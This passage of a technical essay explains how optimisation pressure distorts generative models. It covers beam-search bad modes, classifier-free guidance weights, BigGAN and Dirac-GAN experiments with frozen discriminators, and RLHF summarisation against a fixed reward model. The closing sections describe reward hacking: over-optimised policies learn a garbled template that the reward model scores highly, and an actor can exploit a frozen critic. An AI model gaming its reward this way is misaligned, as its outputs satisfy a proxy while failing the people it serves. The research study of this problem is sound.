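A biased coin shows why. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable exact sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every flip. Its probability is

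$$0.6^{100} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{-23}$$

Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable:

$$0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-30}$$

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is less likely, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ of them, and together they account for about 8 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of runs have between 50 and 70 heads. Someone who repeated the 100 flips a billion times a second would wait almost half a million years, on average, to see 100 heads. Anyone who judged the coin by its most likely sequence would wrongly conclude that it never lands tails.

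Eikema and Aziz checked whether translation models behave like this coin. They trained models between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. Depending on the languages and the kind of text, between 2.8 and 33.3 per cent of sentences got an empty translation at least once. Those sentences got one only 1.2 times in 1,000 draws on average. Even at 33.3 per cent, that is about one empty translation in every 2,500 draws overall. The samples also matched human translations more closely than beam search output did in length and, mostly, in word choice and order.

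However, random samples scored lower than beam search as translations. On English-to-German news, a single sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9. A model's samples can have roughly the right statistics overall even when many of them are poor.

Eikema and Aziz therefore tried a method that uses the whole distribution. It draws 30 translations and picks the one that is most similar, on average, to the others:

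$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\left(y^{(s)}, h\right)$$

Here $S$ is 30, the $y^{(s)}$ are the sampled translations, $h$ is a candidate from among them, and $u$ measures similarity. An empty translation scores badly because it is unlike nearly all the other samples. For the Nepali and Sinhala models, which had little training data, this method averaged 26.0 on text from outside the training domain, against 24.3 for beam search. For English news translated into German it scored 31.5, still below beam search. This method also picks the candidate with the highest score, so whether maximising does harm depends on the score used and on which candidates the search can reach.

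A model can have an empty output as its mode even if it has learned its data perfectly, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) showed in *MAP's not dead yet*. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a paper, and a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are instead one of 10 bad texts. Each bad text has probability $\varepsilon/10$, and each good abstract has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$, so a bad text is more probable than any good abstract once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the data perfectly must have a bad text as its mode, although sampling from it would almost never produce one. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, bad examples would have to make up more than a third of the data for the mode to be bad.

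This explanation predicts that open-ended requests should have bad modes more often, because the probability of a good answer is split among more alternatives. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its most probable reply was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For two versions trained further on instructions and full replies, the shares were 16 and 7.7 per cent. These models also had other bad modes, such as repeating part of the prompt. In a translation model and a story-writing model, however, the most probable text of a fixed length was nearly always fluent once it was long enough, though the researchers could search only up to 12 tokens.

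They also gave an example in which the mode is better than a sample. If a model writes 100-word stories and each word has a 10 per cent chance of a spelling mistake, a random story has 10 mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Yet the most probable story has no mistakes. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agreed with Eikema and Aziz that one should not judge a model by its mode alone, but focused more on why modes are bad and whether search can still be useful if it avoids bad modes.

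A bad mode is weak evidence that a model is unsound, because a perfect model can have one too. It is still some evidence, since the stronger network in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment had half as many empty modes as the standard one.

### Guidance weight in diffusion models

In translation, developers learned to stop the search early. Makers of diffusion models instead give users a setting that controls how strongly the process pushes towards a match with the prompt. An early version of this idea used a separate classifier to steer the image towards a label. Lu explains why that is a weak guide: a classifier can ignore most of an image and still predict the label correctly. In 2022 Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced classifier-free guidance, which needs only one diffusion model. During training, the program sometimes hides the caption, so the network learns to estimate the noise in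 an image both with a caption and without one. When a user asks for a picture, the program combines the two estimates at each step:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + w\left[\epsilon(x_t, y) - \epsilon(x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the estimate without the prompt, $\epsilon(x_t, y)$ is the estimate with it, and $w$ is the guidance weight. The combined estimate equals the estimate without the prompt at $w = 0$ and the estimate with it at $w = 1$. Above 1, it goes past the estimate with the prompt, farther from the one without it. If the estimates for one pixel are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the combined estimate is 0.9 at a weight of 7 and 1.4 at a weight of 12.

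The bracketed difference does the work of a classifier, because it points in the direction that makes the image a better match for the prompt. Roughly speaking, guidance changes the target distribution to one proportional to

$$p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^{w}$$

where $p(x)$ measures how realistic an image is and $p(y \mid x)$ how well it fits the prompt. If two equally realistic images have fits of 0.9 and 0.6, the better fit makes one image 1.5 times as probable as the other at a weight of 1. At 7 it is 17 times as probable, and at 12 about 130 times. As $w$ grows, fit matters more and realism matters less, so sampling becomes more like a search for the best-fitting image. The formula is only approximate. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that guided sampling misses this target even when both distributions are simple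 one-dimensional bell curves.

*Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) tests a few guidance weights in a method for producing a diffusion model's typical picture of a concept. Weights from 1 to 5 gave malformed results, such as distorted leaves on a monstera plant, and weights such as 12 gave garish, oversaturated colours. The researchers used 7 throughout, although the best weight was higher for monstera plants than for zebras. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, lists other problems with strong guidance: fine texture disappears, the overall brightness drifts, a push towards one attribute in the prompt disrupts another, and the pictures become more alike.

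This failure is much closer to normal use than the one found by exact search in translation. A weight of 12 is less than twice the usual 7, and anyone whose program exposes the setting can choose it. The sweep also supports a dependence claim in both directions, because that method produced good pictures only when the weight was neither too low nor too high. These works don't support a rate claim, because they don't report how many people choose each weight or how many pictures are flawed at each one.

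### Why strong guidance distorts images

Researchers disagree about the cause. A common explanation is that nearly all arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic images occupy only a thin, curved region, or manifold, of the space of possible images. A weight above 1 continues in a straight line past both noise estimates, and that line soon leaves the curved region. *CACFG* (2026) credits this explanation to Chung and colleagues. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) adds that the standard formula treats all directions in image space alike, and proposes a correction that accounts for the region's shape and adjusts the strength automatically.

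Errors in the noise estimates also grow with the weight. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\hat{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - (w-1)\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

so at a weight of 7 the program takes seven times one estimate and subtracts six times the other. An error that affects both equally partly cancels and keeps its original size. If it affects only the estimate with the prompt, it becomes seven times as large.

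Chidambaram and colleagues analysed a simplified case mathematically, with two classes of data in one dimension. They found that strong guidance pushes samples to the outer edge of the chosen class, and that a small error can then send them well outside it. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) argues that with many classes in many dimensions, this happens only to classes on the outside of the data, because a class surrounded by others has no open side for samples to move into. With only two classes in one dimension, both are on the outside, so the simpler analysis could not show this difference.

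*Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) finds that guided samples overshoot the average of their class and vary too little, but that the relative overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 would make it about ten times smaller. Users still see strong guidance harm images, although images have so many dimensions that this result alone would suggest little harm. This may be partly because the effect grows with the number of classes. The mathematics covers a few neat clusters of data, whereas a text-to-image model has to handle a vast range of prompts.

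*CACFG* summarises the view of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that guidance in the early, noisy steps commits the image too soon to one of a few possibilities, and that guidance in the last steps changes little. They therefore apply guidance only in the middle steps. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute oversaturation to the broad patches of colour and brightness in an image, where they found that redundant information builds up from step to step. Reducing the influence of that build-up lessened the oversaturation in several versions of Stable Diffusion and in one other model.

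A successful fix is some evidence for the explanation behind it, but quite different fixes work for oversaturation. Clipping extreme pixel values or rescaling the guidance term can also reduce it. All of these fixes limit how far guidance moves the image, so each could help even if the theory behind it is wrong. *CACFG* makes a similar point about the manifold correction and the restricted interval, which both amount to changing the guidance weight during sampling.

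*CACFG* also describes an explanation of why a weight above 1 helps. A network of limited size gives too much probability to regions where real images are rare, especially when it has no prompt. Moving away from the estimate made without the prompt therefore also moves the image back towards realistic ones. On this account, moderate guidance corrects an error the network made during training.

In ordinary use, diffusion models often sample with a deliberate push towards a higher score, which complicates the claim that they merely sample from what they have learned. Their outputs stay realistic only if that push is moderate, as one of Soares's defenders pointed out in 2022. The commenter who favoured diffusion planners reported that giving the scoring part of those planners more influence similarly produced plans that scored higher but were less and less realistic.

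## Freezing one half of a generative adversarial network

In the dispute over face generators, a commenter called DaemonicSigil predicted that a GAN's generator would start to produce strange, inhuman images if it kept training after its discriminator had stopped. Researchers had already run this experiment on BigGAN, a GAN that makes images of a requested class, such as a breed of dog. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced the model, which set a record for image quality on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

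### BigGAN with a frozen discriminator

BigGAN also broke down in ordinary training. Its images improved for a long time, then went from their best to their worst within a few hundred iterations, or rounds of training. Larger versions broke down sooner. Training lasted the full million iterations with batches of 256 to 1,024 images, but collapsed after 732,000 with batches of 2,048. Wider networks cut this to about 295,000, and the final design lasted about 165,000 on average. Brock and colleagues accepted this because the larger versions made much better images before they collapsed, and they used a copy of the model saved shortly beforehand.

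To look for the cause, they took copies saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, changed one thing and resumed training. When they froze the generator, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, above 300.

BigGAN's loss makes it possible to work out what a value of 300 means. It uses the hinge loss instead of the logarithmic one given earlier:

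$$J_D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max(0,\, 1 - a(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max(0,\, 1 + a(G(z)))\right]$$

Here $a$ is the discriminator's raw score, which is high for images it rates as real. Raising a real photograph's score above 1 does not lower the discriminator's training loss any further. A frozen discriminator gives real photographs the same scores as before, so the rise must have come from the synthetic images, which must have scored close to 300 on average, hundreds of points above what training requires of a real photograph. Brock and colleagues report this run's loss but do not describe its images, so the run confirms that the generator breaks down but not that its images look inhuman.

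The experiment is good evidence for a dependence claim. The original run, in which both networks kept training, lasted another 10,000 or 20,000 iterations from the same starting point, so it serves as a control. Brock and colleagues also tried milder changes:

| Change to the saved model | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate for the discriminator | Immediate collapse |
| Lower learning rate for the generator | Collapse came later, sometimes by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse |
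| More discriminator updates per generator update | No effect, or a later collapse with the same loss of progress |
| Higher learning rate for either network or both | Immediate collapse |

Slowing the discriminator, a halfway point between normal training and freezing, had the same result as freezing, so the dependence isn't limited to the extreme setting. However, these models were already close to collapse, and other changes harmed them too. Doubling both learning rates also caused immediate collapse, even though it keeps the balance between the networks the same and a new model can normally start training at those rates. A model saved much earlier might have lasted longer with a slow discriminator.

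It is also unclear whether BigGAN's ordinary collapses have the same cause. Extra discriminator updates did not prevent them, as they should have if the only cause was a discriminator that could not keep up. Brock and colleagues suggested that either a near-optimal discriminator is necessary but not sufficient for stable training, or something in the process stops the discriminator from becoming near-optimal.

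The ordinary runs, unlike the frozen one, give some idea of how often normal training fails, and that rate varies with the data. On a collection of 292 million photographs, far larger than ImageNet, BigGAN stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations. Neither kind of collapse affects people who only make pictures with a finished BigGAN, because both networks have stopped training.

### What the discriminator had memorised

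Brock and colleagues also tested healthy discriminators on real photographs. The discriminators classified more than 98 per cent of the training photographs as real, but only 50 to 55 per cent of photographs they had not trained on. Brock and colleagues concluded that the discriminators had memorised the training set, but did not consider this a fault, since a discriminator's job is to give the generator a useful signal.

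The online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* pointed out a puzzle in these figures. A discriminator that accepted only memorised photographs would reject nearly all new ones, so its accuracy on them should be close to zero, not 50 per cent. The person who raised the puzzle came to think that a discriminator's output is more or less nonsense for any image unlike both its training photographs and the generator's output. "Memorised" also can't mean that the network stored the photographs. The 88 million parameters in BigGAN's discriminator take up about 0.35 gigabytes at four bytes each, while ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs take up more than 60 gigabytes at the size BigGAN used.

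If the scores are unreliable away from those two groups of images, that would explain why freezing does so much damage. Each generator update changes the synthetic images a little, and they soon become unlike anything the discriminator trained on. The collapse is also weak evidence in the dispute over faces, because a network that accepts only about half of all new photographs has not learned in general what a photograph looks like. A search that exploits its scores therefore shows little about networks that have learned this.

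Nobody has shown that memorisation causes the ordinary collapses. The stable runs on 292 million photographs fit the idea, because 500,000 iterations would show the discriminator each photograph only three or four times. But Brock and colleagues report no memorisation test for those runs, and when they tried to limit memorisation on ImageNet with a smaller discriminator, training got worse.

### A GAN with two parameters

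BigGAN is too large for anyone to follow every step of a collapse. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, which is small enough to work out by hand. Every item of real data is the number 0. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator also has one parameter, $\psi$, and gives any number $x$ the raw score $\psi x$. Training should end with $\theta = 0$, where the generator's output matches the data, and $\psi = 0$, where every number gets the same score.

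With the minimax loss, one round of training is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - h\,\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\psi$$

where $h$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the second update uses the new value of $\psi$. Suppose that $h = 1$ and training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = -1$. The negative slope gives higher scores to numbers farther left, so at first it moves the generator towards the data. The table gives the generator's output $\theta$ in three runs from this starting point. In the last one, the discriminator also has a gradient penalty, a cost for steep slopes.

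| Rounds | Discriminator frozen | Both networks training | Both training, with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.24 | 0.58 |
| 5 | −1.11 | −1.45 | 0.36 |
| 7 | −2.73 | −1.08 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −5.64 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With the discriminator frozen, the generator almost matches the data after three rounds. But the discriminator's score still rises to the left, so the generator passes the data and keeps moving left forever. The discriminator's slope gives the direction of the data from the generator's starting point, but not where they are. With the non-saturating loss, the generator would slow down as it moved away but would not turn back.

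When both networks train, the discriminator's slope starts to reverse after the generator passes zero, and eventually brings the generator back. The slope is steepest just as the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots again on the other side. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with extremely small updates, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the pair circles the solution. If the two networks update simultaneously rather than in turn, the pair spirals outwards. Near the centre, each update multiplies its distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + h^2/4}$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by only about 0.12 per cent per update, but after 1,000 updates it is 3.5 times as large.

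The gradient penalty adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ to the discriminator's loss, where $\gamma$ sets its strength. This works like friction on a swinging pendulum. Close to the solution, two numbers describe the motion:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}$$

A negative real part means the pair approaches the solution, and an imaginary part means it circles. Without a penalty, $\lambda = \pm 0.5i$, so the pair only circles. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the values are about $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$, and the pair spirals slowly inward. At $\gamma = 1$, the strength in the table, both values are $-0.5$ and the circling disappears.

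The penalised GAN is clearly the better of the two that train normally, but freezing the discriminator at the start would not reveal this. The penalty affects only the discriminator's updates, so it does nothing once the discriminator is frozen. Both generators would follow the same path to −5.64, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The test shows only that each GAN depends on a discriminator that keeps training.

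How quickly the generator leaves might still be informative if the experimenter first trained each GAN for a while. After ten rounds in the example, the discriminator's slope is −0.06 with the penalty and 1.59 without it. With both discriminators frozen at that point, the next update would move the generator by 0.03 with the penalty and by 0.81 without it. The generator of a fully settled GAN would not move. Brock and colleagues froze only BigGANs, so their experiment does not show whether real GANs differ in this way.

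The penalty has mixed effects on real images. Mescheder and colleagues used it to train one model on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where their unpenalised GAN quickly lost most of its variety. In BigGAN, the recommended strength prevented collapse but reduced the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, by 45 per cent. Even the weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse reduced the score by 20 per cent. Brock and colleagues therefore preferred to let BigGAN collapse and use a copy saved earlier.

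### Freezing the generator

A year before BigGAN, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze the other half, the generator, in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained an early image GAN called a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data), then froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. Each time, the discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero, even after 25 epochs, when they considered the generator's images "remarkably good". In some runs, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations.

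Arjovsky and Bottou explained this with geometry. BigGAN's generator, for example, turns 120 random numbers and a class label into 49,152 pixel values. Its images of any one class therefore lie on surfaces with at most 120 dimensions, inside a space with 49,152. Real photographs probably also lie on a low-dimensional surface. Two such surfaces rarely coincide over a sizeable area, just as two wires bent at random in a room are unlikely to share a stretch. A perfect discriminator can therefore exist even if every synthetic image is extremely close to a real one.

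A new discriminator's perfect accuracy is weak evidence that a generator is bad, because generators from all three stages of training failed this test. Arjovsky and Bottou were more concerned about how such a discriminator affects the generator's next update. A perfect discriminator returns 1 for every real image and 0 for every synthetic one. A small change to a synthetic image therefore leaves its score at 0, and the generator gets no indication of which changes would help.

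They proved a limit on how strong the guidance can be when the discriminator is nearly perfect. For the minimax loss,

$$\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G_\theta(z))\right)\right] \right\rVert < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

The left side is the size of the generator's gradient. On the right, $\epsilon$ limits how far the discriminator's scores and slopes are from those of a perfect discriminator, and $M$ limits how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its parameters. If $M$ is 10, the gradient must be smaller than 1.11 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and than about 0.01 when $\epsilon$ is 0.001. In their experiments the gradient shrank quickly, in one case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator updates.

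They reported a separate problem with the non-saturating loss, $-\log D$. Its gradient did not vanish. Unless the generator had already converged, the gradient grew and became more erratic as the new discriminator trained, and updates that used it made the images noticeably worse.

The gradient of $-\log D$ includes division by $D$, which helps to explain this. If the discriminator's score for a synthetic image should be 0.001, the gradient should be multiplied by 1,000, but a tiny error that lowers the score to 0.0005 doubles the multiplier to 2,000. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the errors in the discriminator's scores and slopes are independent random noise, each part of the generator's update follows a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so common in this distribution that averaging over more samples does not make the average steadier. They acknowledged that the assumption of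 independent noise was too strong, so they also measured the gradients.

### The reply from Fedus and colleagues

When Fedus and colleagues replied that vanishing gradients were a problem of the little-used minimax loss, they were answering mainly a follow-up paper by Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Bottou. For a synthetic image that the discriminator confidently rejects, with $D = 0.001$, the two losses have these slopes:

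| Loss | Slope with respect to $D$ | Slope of $D$ with respect to the raw score | Slope of the loss with respect to the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, $\log(1-D)$ | −1.001 | 0.000999 | −0.001 |
| Non-saturating, $-\log D$ | −1,000 | 0.000999 | −0.999 |

The discriminator's output is almost flat in both rows. The non-saturating loss divides by $D$, which cancels this flatness and gives the generator a signal about 1,000 times as strong.

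Fedus and colleagues then tested a thought experiment from the follow-up paper. All the real data lie on one line, and the generator's output starts on another line parallel to it. In theory, a generator trained with the minimax loss against a perfect discriminator reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is $\log 2$ for two parallel lines that do not touch, however far apart they are, so it provides no gradient to move the generator's line closer. Fedus and colleagues ran the experiment with the non-saturating loss, and the generator's line moved onto the line of real data.

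They noted that one success is enough to refute a claim that the task is impossible. It does not show how often a GAN will succeed. Over 1,000 runs at each setting, the non-saturating GAN without a gradient penalty was the most sensitive to its hyperparameters of the versions they compared. Its results could get worse when they increased the number of dimensions without changing the learning rate.

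Their sweep on a toy problem helps to connect the frozen-generator experiment with normal training. Five discriminator updates per generator update did no harm, but 100 did. BigGAN used two, and Fedus and colleagues used one for most of their image experiments. Arjovsky and Bottou trained new discriminators for thousands of updates against a frozen generator. On the toy problem, then, the damage from too much discriminator training appeared well outside the normal range.

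However, highly accurate discriminators also occur in normal training. BigGAN's discriminator had a loss near zero and recognised more than 98 per cent of its training photographs as real, while the generator made the best ImageNet pictures of its time. In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) found that a discriminator from StyleGAN, an earlier version of the face generator described above, could also easily tell most real images from synthetic ones. Arjovsky and Bottou were right that discriminators easily become very accurate, but this has not stopped generators from learning with the losses people use.

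The theorem about vanishing gradients remains true of the minimax loss, and the reply does not refute it or the finding about $-\log D$. Dividing by $D$ strengthens a weak signal but also magnifies any error in it. This may explain the poor results at 100 updates, although Fedus and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### What the non-saturating loss favours

Shannon and colleagues later corrected a point on each side. Arjovsky and Bottou had shown that, with the best possible discriminator, the non-saturating loss pushes the generator to reduce

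$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q)$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real images, $q$ is the generator's, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The minus sign worried them, because it seemed to reward the generator for being different from the data. But if $m$ is an equal mixture of $p$ and $q$, the whole expression simplifies to

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, p)$$

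which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the minus sign is harmless.

Fedus and colleagues took their results as evidence against the view that GAN training reduces a divergence. Shannon and colleagues replied that the non-saturating loss does reduce a divergence, though not the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their derivation assumes that both distributions give every possible image some probability. The distributions in the parallel-lines experiment violate this assumption, so the derivation does not fully explain why that experiment worked.

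Their formula does help explain a common weakness of GANs in normal use. Suppose that real pictures are half cats and half dogs, except for one in a million, which is a shapeless blob. If a generator makes only cats, $\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, p)$ is about 0.13. If it makes equal numbers of cats and dogs but one picture in ten is a blob, the value is about 0.49. The loss penalizes occasional bad pictures far more than a complete lack of dogs. Generators trained this way therefore tend to make convincing pictures with too little variety, a problem that neither freezing experiment measures.

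### R3GAN

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued against the common belief that GANs are inherently hard to train. They changed two parts of the loss. The first change made the discriminator's loss depend on the difference between a synthetic image's score and a real one's, instead of on each score separately. This makes the generator less likely to move all its images just past a single boundary between real and synthetic, which is one way it can lose variety.

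They also applied gradient penalties to both real and synthetic images. A test on StackedMNIST, a set of images with 1,000 different combinations of handwritten digits, showed the effect of each change:

| Discriminator loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Training failed | 693 combinations produced |
| Based on score differences | Training failed | All 1,000 produced |

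Mescheder and colleagues had proved that a penalty on real images alone makes training converge if it starts close enough to the solution. Huang and colleagues suggest that this penalty does not help early in training, when synthetic images are so unlike real ones that it hardly affects the discriminator's slope near the synthetic images. With the loss based on score differences, no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented the failure. The Dirac-GAN could not have revealed this problem, because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so the penalties on real and synthetic data are identical. A toy model like this can explain one way that training fails, but a remedy that works in it may not be enough for a real network.

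Huang and colleagues also simplified and modernised the network, and called the result R3GAN. They evaluated it by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On face images 256 pixels wide, R3GAN scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. On small ImageNet pictures, R3GAN scored 2.09 with a single pass through the network, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 and needed 79 passes. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet pictures or on making images from text.

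R3GAN is evidence that some of the instability people associated with GANs came from particular losses and network designs. It does not show that a GAN can do without a continually trained discriminator, because R3GAN's generator still learns from one that trains alongside it. Huang and colleagues did not test what happens if the discriminator stops training.

Discriminators also remain useful outside pure GANs. DDGAN, one of the systems in Huang and colleagues' comparison, combines one with a diffusion model so that it can make an image in four steps instead of hundreds. Other developers use discriminators to train fast copies of slow diffusion models. Some researchers now train language models against a critic that keeps learning, while an outside checker supplies correct answers. Users of an image generator normally receive only the generator, so it has no discriminator to exploit after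 training.

### Actors and critics

DaemonicSigil made the prediction about frozen discriminators to draw a lesson about actor–critic systems in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic learns from the rewards that arrive, while the actor learns from the critic's estimates. If people supply the rewards by labelling good and bad behaviour, the critic stops learning when the labels stop. DaemonicSigil warned that the actor could then find behaviour that the critic rates highly but people would not want.

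BigGAN's collapse supports the general mechanism. In both GANs and actor-critic systems, one network learns to raise the score it gets from another, and if the scoring network is frozen, continued training can exploit its errors. Like a discriminator, a critic can go out of date, because many critics estimate how well the current actor will do, and those estimates may no longer hold once the actor's behavior changes.

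But a discriminator is especially unsuitable for freezing, because its scores are tied to one generator at one moment and need not be highest for the best possible image. A critic estimates reward, which can be highest in the right place. Suppose that a fixed critic in the Dirac-GAN gave each number $x$ the score $-x^2$ instead of $\psi x$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update would multiply the generator's output by 0.8. After ten updates the output would have moved from 1 to about 0.11, and it would keep approaching the data. So whether freezing is safe depends on where the critic's score is highest within the actor's reach. The highest score of BigGAN's frozen discriminator was in the wrong place, but this does not show that every critic would have the same problem.

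The actor may also have less information to exploit than a GAN's generator, which receives the discriminator's gradient, indicating how to change every pixel to raise the score. Many actors receive only an estimate of how good each action they tried was, so they have to find the critic's errors by trial and error. The two designs can overlap. *ACtuAL* (2017), for example, trains a generator through a separate learned critic because gradients from a discriminator can't easily pass through discrete data such as words. Searching without gradients is usually slower, but a long enough search can still find the critic's mistakes.

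The argument applies only if the actor keeps training after the critic has stopped. If developers stop both at once, this failure cannot develop, just as it cannot in a finished image generator. If rewards come from a game's score, the critic can keep learning without human labels. The warning applies best when human judgements run out but training continues, as when developers train a language model against a fixed reward model.

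## Training a language model against a fixed reward model

Freezing a GAN's discriminator is an unusual intervention, but developers who train language models on human feedback usually freeze the reward model. The main reason is the cost of labels. GAN training can label images as real or generated automatically, but a reward model needs people to compare replies. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* describes an early project in which researchers collected these comparisons while the policy was training and kept updating the reward model. They needed this to get their best summaries, but a bug in any component broke the whole system, and the labels had to come back quickly, which made their quality hard to control.

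In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to collecting comparisons in large batches. They trained a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, then trained a policy against that model while keeping it fixed. The stress condition is to push the policy's score from the fixed model much higher than a developer who wanted good replies would.

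### The summarisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. Their labellers compared two summaries at a time, and the reward model learned to give each summary a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of 1 point means that a labeller should prefer the higher-scoring summary 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95 per cent. The policy started as a copy of a model trained on human-written summaries, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Further training then maximised the usual objective, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that maximises this exactly has a simple form:

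$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two summaries start out equally probable and one scores 2 points higher. At $\beta = 1$, the higher-scoring one becomes 7.4 times as probable as the other, and at $\beta = 0.1$, about 485 million times as probable. With a weak penalty, sampling from the policy is close to searching for the highest-scoring summary.

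At sensible settings the method worked well. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on human examples, the figure was 43 per cent. A larger policy reached about 70 per cent, or 65 per cent after correcting for the greater length of its summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the whole procedure with open models and again found quality gains that grew with model size.

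### From usable summaries to garbled ones

Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies with different values of $\beta$ against an earlier version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the quality predicted by the reward model kept rising. The labellers' preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with their choices.

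OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows what happened to the text. A 28-year-old man in San Jose had asked whether it was too late for him to take up gymnastics. These extracts come from summaries of his post by three policies:

| KL distance from the starting model | Extract from the summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Is it too late for me to be a gymnaste?!" |
| 9 | "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time" |
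| 260 | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" |

The summary at 9 also includes his question and his city. The one at 260 adds a complaint about his fitness and ends with a crude plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from an over-optimised policy, on subjects including a broken fridge and a roommate's rent. All eight contain triple question marks, "negatively effecting" and "pls". The policy had learned a template that the reward model scored highly, and fitted each post into it.

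These distances are averages of a logarithm, so the gap between 9 and 260 is larger than it looks. At a distance of 9, a typical summary is about 8,000 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. At 260, it is about $10^{113}$ times as probable. Spread over 48 tokens, the factor per token is roughly 1.2 at a distance of 9 and 225 at 260.

Nobody would release the policy at 260, but human preference rose and fell gradually, so the sweep shows no sharp line between normal use and over-optimisation. OpenAI found that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1 per cent of human-written ones. The sweep is good evidence for a dependence claim: this method improves summaries only if something limits how far the policy is optimised for the reward.

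### A reward model in place of people

Mapping the curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had six billion parameters and was trained on real human comparisons, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better reply in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they raised the replies' scores on a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the same replies.

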